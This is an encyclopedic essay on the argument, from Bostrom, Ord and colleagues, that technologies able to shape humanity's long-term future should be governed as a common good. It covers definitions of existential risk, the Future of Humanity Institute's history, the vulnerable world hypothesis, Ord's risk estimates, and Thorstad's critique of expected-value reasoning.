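# Existential leverage: the argument that technologies able to shape humanity's whole future should be a common good

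## What the argument claims and where it came from

Some technologies may be powerful enough to destroy humanity's long-term future, and these or others may be able to improve it enormously. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, philosophers who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that everyone therefore has a stake in how such technologies develop. Bostrom and several colleagues added that the gains from the most powerful of them should go to everyone. "Existential leverage" is a descriptive label for a technology's capacity to raise or lower the value of humanity's entire future, rather than an established term in Bostrom's or Ord's writings.

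The argument has four steps:

1. Some technologies can decide humanity's long-term future.
2. Everyone bears the risk that they go wrong, including people not yet born.
3. States, companies and individuals who act separately will supply too little protection from that risk.
4. So humanity should govern these technologies, and share their gains, as a common good.

This argument is reconstructed from separate works that Bostrom and his colleagues wrote over about twenty years. The first three steps appear briefly in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), an essay written before the institute existed. Bostrom surveyed the ways humanity might be ruined and concluded that the worst came from human activity, mostly from technologies that nobody had yet built, such as self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, engineered viruses, and an artificial intelligence with badly chosen goals. Humanity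 has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some evidence that they will not destroy it in the next hundred, but it has no such record with its own inventions. Bostrom cautioned that the record may make nature look safer than it is, because a species that natural disasters had wiped out would not be around to count them.

Step 1 covers benefits as well as dangers. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord said that increasingly powerful technologies create risks for humanity's whole future and also bring "many, many benefits". Bostrom went further, counting a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster in itself. On that view, a lasting ban on dangerous technology would not avoid existential disaster, which is why the argument concludes that such technology should be governed.

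It is hard to dispute that everyone now alive bears the risk, since extinction would spare nobody. Unborn people are a harder case. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh called them unrepresented stakeholders because they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. But he also noted that on a strict "person-affecting" view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, people who never come into existence have lost nothing. This difficulty is smaller for a catastrophe that leaves people alive in a ruined world, because those people would exist to suffer it.

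Step 3 rests on a point from economics. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that even a large nation that pays for safety receives only a small part of the benefit.

The 2002 essay covers only part of step 4. In it, Bostrom wanted an institutional framework in which all people would fairly share the cost of, and responsibility for, reducing existential risk. The claim about sharing gains came later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its "common good principle" holds that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for everyone's benefit and in the service of widely shared ideals. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", an advance promise by a firm to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI.

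Someone could accept the first three steps without going further. Leigh made a version of all three in his lecture and said he was not advocating any single policy. If separate actors supply too little safety, the natural conclusion is that they should pay for more of it together. Concluding that they should also share the profits requires a further premise, such as that whoever bears a risk has a claim on what others earn by taking it.

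### What counts as an existential risk

In the 2002 essay, Bostrom called a risk existential if its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he reworded the definition to cover two outcomes: the "premature" extinction of intelligent life from Earth, and a drastic loss, never made good, of its potential for "desirable" development.

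The word "premature" narrows the definition. If humanity achieves most of what it could and then dies out because the universe can no longer support life, Bostrom counts that as an existential success. The word "desirable" makes explicit that the definition depends partly on a judgement of value. Two people who agree on every fact about a possible future may still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Bostrom accepted this and concluded that even if a reliable genie offered humanity any future it liked, and everyone agreed on the wish, humanity would still face the existential risk of choosing badly.

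The 2013 paper defines four classes of existential catastrophe in terms of "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover, or because a stable world regime blocks further progress.
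- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right. Bostrom's example is a rich civilisation of machines that have replaced biological minds but are not conscious.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later.

"Humanity" in these definitions means intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it would include descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens*.

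The threshold for an existential risk is very high. The 2002 essay classes a genocide as "terminal" for its victims but local, and a conventional world war as global but "endurable", because humanity could recover. Bostrom also put a nuclear war between India and Pakistan below the threshold, while stressing that falling below it does not make a disaster acceptable. A danger can qualify even if it later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still called the test the first human-made existential risk, because decisions should be based on how probable a danger is given what people know at the time.

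### Four meanings of "common good"

The phrase "common good" can refer to at least four things, and the debate about powerful technologies tends to run them together.

"Common good" can mean four things. The first is what economists call a public good, which nobody can be kept from enjoying and which one person's use does not diminish. National defence is the textbook case. The second is a resource that a group owns jointly, as villagers might own a pasture. The third is something run for everyone's benefit, whoever owns or manages it. The fourth is something that everyone has a say in controlling.

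Many laboratories can use the same vaccine recipe without depleting it, but a firm can exclude others through a patent or secrecy. Whether the recipe is a common good in any of the four senses depends on the arrangements around it.

| What happens to the recipe | Public good in economics? | Owned in common? | Run for everyone's benefit? | Does everyone have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm publishes it and gives up all rights | Yes | No, nobody owns it | No, nobody runs it | No |
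| A charity holds the patent and licenses it only to makers who sell at cost | No | No | Yes | No |
| All the world's states hold the patent jointly and vote to charge a high fee | No | Yes | No | Yes, through governments |
| A firm holds the patent, but a body elected by everyone decides who may use it | No | No | Depends on the decisions | Yes |

A country without a vaccine factory could get nothing from the first row, even though it may look like the most generous. The recipe is also distinct from the protection it brings. If enough people take the vaccine to stop the disease from spreading, the resulting safety is a public good even when the recipe is a trade secret.

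The same distinction matters for the argument. When Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk a global public good, he was using the term in its economic sense. Step 4 is about the technology itself, and mostly about its purpose and control. Bostrom noted in his 2013 paper that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet. Everybody on Earth would be protected, but it would not follow that everybody owned the rockets or had a vote on launching them. Shared ownership or control would need a separate justification.

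Benefiting everyone can conflict with giving everyone a say. In 2002 Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had worked out how to build almost any structure atom by atom, and that dangerous self-replicating machines would soon be easy to make. He thought most nations would agree to regulation, but that if some refused and persuasion failed, a coalition would have to force them to sign, and might act before they had attacked anyone. He added that it might be right to compensate the people of the offending country. On his account, the intervention would save those people along with everyone else, but they would have had no part in the decision.

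The later proposals are also narrower than the phrase "common good" suggests. Under a windfall clause, the firm would keep and control its technology and give up only some of the profits. The common good principle sets a purpose and appeals to shared ideals, but does not by itself give anyone a vote.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute began with a gift from James Martin, who had made his money in information technology. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the biggest donation in the university's history, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers in the Faculty of Philosophy for three years. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the school's direct funding ended in 2012, though the institute's final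 report counts a further £1.2 million from one of the school's programmes between 2012 and 2014.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account of who did what at the institute. Anders Sandberg was one of its first researchers and acknowledges writing as an insider, so the report is more reliable on dates and projects than on the institute's importance. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their effort went into the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for it. Work on catastrophes grew at the same time, with a conference and a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković in 2008.

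AI became a leading concern almost by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined in 2011 and 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman also built a model of a race between AI developers, in which a winner-takes-all prize pushes competitors to sacrifice caution for speed. The model applies step 3 of the argument to a single technology.

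The work on governing AI and spreading its benefits came mainly after 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived to set up a programme on AI governance. The programme became the institute's largest team. This work includes O'Keefe's windfall clause and a study by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

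Ord had helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. At the institute he also wrote on how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. In 2015 he and Owen Cotton-Barratt redefined existential risk in terms of the expected value of the future. His book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to general readers. Sandberg studied brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's workings into software, and the physical limits on what a far-future civilisation could do. Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could deliver most of its benefits as a set of services, without any single system pursuing its own goals. Gregory Lewis, Cassidy Nelson and Andrew Snyder-Beattie were among those who worked on biological risks.

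Money stopped being the institute's main constraint after *Superintelligence* was published. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to about 40. Much of the second grant remained unspent. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and in 2021 the AI governance team left the university to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

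People disagree about why. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Its staff jokingly measured bureaucracy in "Oxfords", with one Oxford equal to the 308 emails it once took to get a small grant into their account. Ough also heard criticism of the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member, wrote that it had suffered badly for being uncooperative. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he told Bostrom that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg conceded that he and his colleagues had put too little effort into university politics and had several times misjudged how their messages would be received elsewhere in Oxford. The university gave Ough only the general statement it had already issued, so its detailed reasons are not on the record.

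## How a technology could change the whole long-term future

Most inventions affect the distant future only by arriving sooner or later than they might have. Ord (2020) argued in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, on the website Edge, that if the industrial revolution had not started when it did, people would probably have learned to use fossil fuels later. Someone living ten thousand years from now might hardly notice the delay. A technology has existential leverage only if it does something that later generations cannot undo and that would not have happened anyway.

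Extinction is the clearest case. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord points out that it could happen in our time, that humanity could not recover from it, and that people acting together could prevent it. Preventing it this decade would therefore matter in proportion to the whole future that extinction would have cut off.

In his 2002 essay, Bostrom described Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive virus for pest control and accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect people, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the research soon appeared in the open literature. Even then, a virus would have to reach remote and isolated groups to end the species, so a pandemic could be the worst disaster in history without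 ending humanity's future.

It is harder to judge whether civilisation could collapse for good. Ord imagines a remnant of perhaps a thousandth of today's population, living with very little opportunity and no way to recover. History is mildly reassuring. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Ord noted that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and that civilisation there did not collapse. But a plague doesn't stop crops from growing, as a nuclear war might. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues worked out that soot from burning cities might rise above the rain clouds, stay there for as long as a decade, and cool the world by more than five degrees on average, with frosts in summer.

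Large numbers of people could also survive under an order that nobody could overthrow, which Ord calls a "world in chains". A totalitarian regime might become permanent in stages. It might at first need to last only twenty years, long enough to put surveillance in every room and have AI flag suspicious behaviour. That might keep it in power for another hundred years, during which it could develop stronger means of control. Ord said he did not know whether this was possible.

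Under the four classes in Bostrom's 2013 paper, a permanent collapse and a regime that stops progress for good are both permanent stagnation. A regime that reached technological maturity and then irreversibly wasted it would be a flawed realisation. Bostrom's four classes in 2002 were "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", and he sorted disasters partly by whether humanity ever became "posthuman", roughly a society of technologically enhanced beings. The 2013 classes depend on how far humanity's technology gets and what humanity does with it.

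### What a small reduction in risk would be worth

Bostrom's 2013 paper also contains the best-known calculation in the field. It has four steps.

1. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That allows 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life.
2. If a life lasts about 100 years, this makes at least 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten thousand trillion.
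3. Suppose that some action lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability, that is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.
4. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives.

"Expected" here means an average weighted by probability. The action would almost certainly make no difference, and all of its value comes from the one-in-a-hundred-million chance that it does. Bostrom regarded 10¹⁶ as a conservative figure because it leaves out settlement of other planets and any minds that run on computers. But the calculation treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, which critics dispute.

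Bostrom concluded from this that people who want to do good impartially should try to make an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, as probable as possible. He named this rule "maxipok". He had already leaned this way in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, where he wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and value a gamble at its average result. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts this before challenging maxipok.

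Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, because there are moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He meant it to help people set priorities when they act out of impersonal concern for the world, rather than out of personal ties such as a parent's to a child. He also distinguished it from "maximin", the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Every option leaves some chance of extinction, so the worst case is always that humanity dies out soon. Bostrom noted that people who followed maximin would therefore have to act as if extinction were near and enjoy themselves while they could.

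### The urn of inventions

The value of reducing risk, however large, matters little in practice if technology is unlikely to create any risk. Bostrom considered this likelihood in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

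Nuclear weapons are his example of a lucky draw. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The draw was lucky because a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make, rather than just a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

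"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper by Nick Bostrom, considers what might have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep the discovery secret, but he would have had to reveal it to explain why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without glass or electricity, and face execution on the spot for owning banned materials. In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is known to have had one. Treaties have helped limit their spread, but so has the difficulty of producing the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.

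The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

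Easy nuclear bombs would be a *Type 1* vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. If just one person in ten million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion contains 800 people who would. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much harm it does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device with a year's work. Most cities would probably survive. If the same work could instead produce a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would need to succeed.

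In a *Type 2a* vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could have struck back after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because neither could find and destroy all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped nearly unharmed. Each side would then have had a reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to.

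In *Type 2b*, many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and together they ruin civilisation. Bostrom's example is a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so that ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

The remaining class, *Type 0*, covers accidents that even a well-coordinated humanity would cause without foreseeing them. Before the American "Castle Bravo" nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, and at most 8 million. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. If the earlier scientists who ruled out setting fire to the atmosphere had made a comparable mistake, and the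 atmosphere had been able to burn, the first nuclear test would have ended human history in 1945.

Bostrom thinks even that imaginary case could be partly a failure of coordination, as in Type 2a, rather than a clean example of Type 0. If the Manhattan Project's calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The distinction matters for the larger argument because cooperation can help with a race but not with an error that everyone shares.

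The vulnerable world hypothesis establishes less about existential leverage than it may seem to, because it could be true even if no technology were able to decide humanity's whole future. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of the world's people die, which today would be about 1.2 billion, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Either would be appalling, but humanity could recover. He set the bar there because he wanted to know when a danger would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and global governance. He mentioned a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes but set it aside.

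Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and writes that humanity has avoided one so far through luck. The record can't show that luck was responsible, since people would have had the same experience if the urn contained no black balls. The nuclear case is better evidence because it involves a specific discovery whose dangers depended on facts that its discoverers could not have known beforehand.

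### Ord on power and wisdom

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) starts from Bostrom's 2002 contrast between natural and human-made dangers. *Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from those dangers had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, compared with about one in seven if the risk had been 0.1 per cent. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 0.1 per cent per century, though Bostrom's caution about inferring safety from that record still applies.

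Ord dates the start of the dangerous period to 1945, when people first gained the power to threaten their whole future. He argues, following Sagan, that this power has grown exponentially while wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He uses "wisdom" to mean the ability to make good decisions for the species, which depends on cooperation between countries as well as individual good sense. A typical species lasts about a million years, so humanity, a fifth of the way through, is something like an adolescent, and a government that looks eight years ahead is like a teenager thinking about the next eight hours.

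One of Ord's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew thought they were under attack, and some had fainted from heat and lack of oxygen. The captain ordered the torpedo fired, and the political officer agreed. On any other submarine in the group that would have been enough, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the whole flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Ord acknowledges that much about the incident remains unclear, and he guesses that humanity would survive even an all-out nuclear war. The example is therefore better evidence of how few people can hold such power than of a near-extinction.

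Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 per cent over the last century and one in six over the next. He offered these as personal judgements that should have the right order of magnitude. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he reviewed the main risks and said which way he thought each had moved. He gave no new numbers, explaining that the originals were heavily rounded and that none had moved very far.

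| Risk | Ord's estimate in 2020, for the next 100 years | Direction by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 | No overall figure |

The total covers risks that the other rows leave out, including unforeseen ones. In the book, Ord called the AI estimate the most speculative. It is also by far the largest, so his total depends heavily on it.

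Ord's revisions to his risk estimates are easier to check than the estimates themselves. The climate risk fell partly because countries had moved off the worst emissions path, and partly because scientists had narrowed their estimates of how far the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. After forty years at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, the likely range was now 2.5 to 4 degrees. Ord distinguishes between people making the world safer and people learning that it was already safer than they had thought.

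Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. Ord was impressed that several Covid vaccines were ready within a year but dismayed by how little governments then spent on preparing for the next outbreak. He also thought that more people might learn from language models how to make dangerous pathogens, which is an example of Bostrom's Type 1 problem.

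In 2024, Ord was somewhat reassured by a change in how leading AI systems worked. The systems he had worried about in the book learned to win games and pursued victory whatever their opponents did to stop them, while the newer language models had learned mainly by imitating human writing. But he also saw a worsening race between the largest technology companies. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said that newer training methods, which reward a model for succeeding at tasks, had made language models "more like agents again", and that this was not very safe. He also said that the case for existential risk from AI was less speculative than it had been in 2020, though he respected the bright people in the field who think it overblown.

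The first of three phases in Ord's strategy for humanity is to reach existential security. He says of existential risk, "We get it low, and we keep it low." If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. If it fell to one in ten thousand per century and stayed there, humanity could expect to last about a million years, as a typical species does. Reaching existential security means dealing with present dangers and then building norms, treaties and institutions that keep new ones under control.

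Ord does not recommend a general slowdown in technology. He told the Future of Life Institute that if humanity were a single player, it could develop its powers more carefully, and the game would be "ours to lose". But if one country holds back, another may go ahead and create a similar risk. Ord also thought that if the few people who worried about humanity's long-term future argued against progress, they would waste their effort and annoy those they needed to persuade. He would rather they worked on improving collective decisions. He also thinks that without technology, humanity would not achieve even 1 per cent of what it could.

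*The Precipice* calls the second phase the long reflection. Once humanity was safe, it could take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what sort of future would be best. Ordinary life would go on meanwhile, and people would not have to agree on everything before doing anything, but they would need to be confident about the general direction before taking irreversible steps. Ord wants people to decide slowly, for example, whether to redesign the species through genetic engineering. The third phase is to achieve humanity's potential, guided by what people concluded in the second.

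### Existential hope

The discussion so far has been almost entirely about losses. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) came to consider gains while trying to repair Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which requires a permanent loss of potential. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity later escaped, the loss would not have been permanent, so it is unclear whether the takeover would count as an existential catastrophe. Yet people worried about existential risk plainly want to prevent such an event.

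Their solution was to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's *expected* value. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escaping the regime is 10 per cent. When the regime takes over, expected value falls from 100 to 10, which is a catastrophe. If the last chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 10 to zero, which is a second catastrophe.

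If humanity escapes instead, expected value jumps from 10 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a jump an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of one an "existential hope". They suggest that the origin of life on Earth was probably an example, and that the rise of intelligence may have been another if it was not inevitable.

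They specify that the probabilities must be objective. Otherwise, merely discovering that humanity's prospects had always been poor would count as a catastrophe. But nobody can observe the objective probability that humanity will flourish, so the definition works better for sorting imaginary cases than for recognising a eucatastrophe as it happens. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves also discusses how useful the idea is likely to be in practice.

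Bostrom's definition already counts a missed eucatastrophe as a catastrophe, because it measures outcomes against the best that humanity could achieve. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this unnatural. If life never arises on a suitable planet, for example, it seems odd to call that a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Their definition also suggests that, besides trying to avert particular threats, people can try to make the world better prepared for whatever comes.

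### Four ways to change a trajectory

Ord's essay on trajectories compares these kinds of work using a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and the value of everything happening to humanity at each moment on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, so the value of changing the future is the difference in area between the old curve and the new one.

Using the graph means assuming that value is roughly a quantity that can be divided up by time and added together. Ord also gives a year in the far future the same weight as this one. The method allows many theories of what is valuable, but it leaves out other kinds of moral considerations, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules.

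Let N be the value per year now, E the value per year at the end, A the average value per year over the whole future, and T the number of years humanity has left. The total value of the future is A × T. Ord considers four idealised changes and compares them with reducing a near-term existential risk.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if the end comes sooner too |
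|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens *d* years earlier | (E − N) × d | −N × d |
| Speed-up | Progress runs *g* times as fast | (E − A) × (1 − 1/g) × T | −A × (1 − 1/g) × T |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount *k* | k × T | Does not apply |
| Enhancement | Every year is *g* times as good | (g − 1) × A × T | Does not apply |
| Lower existential risk | The chance of surviving is *g* times as high | (g − 1) × A × T | Does not apply |

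If an advancement makes everything happen a year earlier, humanity skips one year at today's level and, if the end date is fixed, gets one more year at the final level. The benefit is the difference between those two years and does not depend on how long humanity lasts.

Suppose that value is 1 unit a year now and about 10 units a year for nearly all of the next million years, so the whole future is worth about 10 million units. Moving all progress forward by a year gains at most 9 units. Raising humanity's chance of surviving a near-term danger from 80 to 81 per cent gains 1 per cent of 10 million, or 100,000 units. This is why Ord doubts that speeding up all progress can compete with reducing existential risk, unless it also changes the curve of value over time in a more complicated way. By the same reasoning, a century of long reflection would lose very little value compared with a lasting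 mistake.

An enhancement could be as valuable as a reduction in risk, since the two formulas are the same. But an enhancement counts only if it would not have happened anyway. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably brought it forward without making a permanent difference. The same goes for most scientific discoveries. Ord thinks the best candidates for enhancements are cases of lock-in. If the values that guide humanity will become fixed at some point, improving them beforehand could make every later year better. Existential catastrophes meet the condition more easily, because they are by definition irreversible, or nearly so.

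The last column of the table returns to the urn example. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after somebody discovers it, perhaps something like nuclear weapons but easier to get and even more destructive. Faster progress would mean discovering it sooner, so humanity would end sooner. In the example above, advancing progress by a year would then lose 1 unit instead of gaining 9. The answer could change again if faster progress also reduced the time spent exposed to other dangers.

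Since nobody knows which picture is right, Ord concludes that the usual case for advancing progress in general is much weaker than it looks. He suggests either learning more about how progress and extinction are connected or advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. In his 2024 talk, he gives clean indoor air as an example of progress to advance early. Better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would slow the spread of both natural and engineered diseases, require little from the public, and give an attacker nothing to use.

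## Whether the stakes are as large as the argument needs

Bostrom's calculation that a tiny cut in risk is worth a hundred million lives assumes that humanity will last another billion years if it survives the danger in question. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) asked what such a cut would be worth if the danger never went away.

He began with a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk, *r*, of existential catastrophe. And every such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Humanity's chance of surviving one century is then 1 − r, its chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Weighting each century by the chance of surviving it gives the expected value of the whole future:

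v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries if existential risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r.
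3. The programme is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries, which is also a gain of half a century. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

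In this model, halving existential risk is worth the same however high the risk is, so each percentage point of reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth half a century when the risk is 2 per cent and a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent. A higher risk therefore does not strengthen the case for reducing it, though it is natural to think it would.

With a constant risk of 20 per cent a century and Bostrom's figure of a billion lives a century, the expected number of future lives if humanity survives this century's dangers is five billion, rather than his ten thousand trillion. Reducing existential risk by one in a hundred million, as in his example, would then save an expected 50 lives. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that ignoring this background risk is one of the errors that inflate such estimates.

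Changing the other assumptions helps the argument less than one might expect. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. It would be worth nearly 50,000 centuries if the risk were 0.2 per cent, so growth mostly strengthens the argument for people who already think the future is fairly safe.

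A programme might also reduce the risk in every later century. Cutting it permanently from 20 per cent a century to 2 per cent would add 45 centuries to the value of the future. Ord's existential security is far more ambitious. Permanently lowering the risk from one in six to one in ten thousand would raise the value of the future from 5 centuries to 9,999. Thorstad doubts that anyone can do this deliberately, because institutions founded today, or their descendants, would have to keep working for an extremely long time.

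### Whether the danger will pass

Ord does not expect the risk to stay at one in six. Like Sagan, he thinks that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad extended the model to cover this. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops for good to a lower level, *s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

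fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, and it is always less than fv. The part after it, which can be very large, is the chance of averting a catastrophe this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe period. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

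| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

In the most favourable case, Bostrom's reduction of one in a hundred million in existential risk would be worth about 80,000 lives. So the stakes can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low, far lower than a drop from 20 per cent to 1 per cent would leave it.

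Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so by their reasoning the risk might equally rise. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, partly by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He argues that unity would give a government that now serves 5 per cent of the world's people a constituency at most twenty times as large, so reducing existential risk would matter to it at most twenty times as much. The table requires the risk to fall by a much larger factor.

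This is the weakest part of his case. Only India and China have as much as 5 per cent of the world's people, so the factor would be higher for every other country. How much a united government would care also doesn't determine how far the risk would fall. A single government would have no rivals, so it would not face the pressure of a race, which may lead competitors to take a risk that none of them would take alone.

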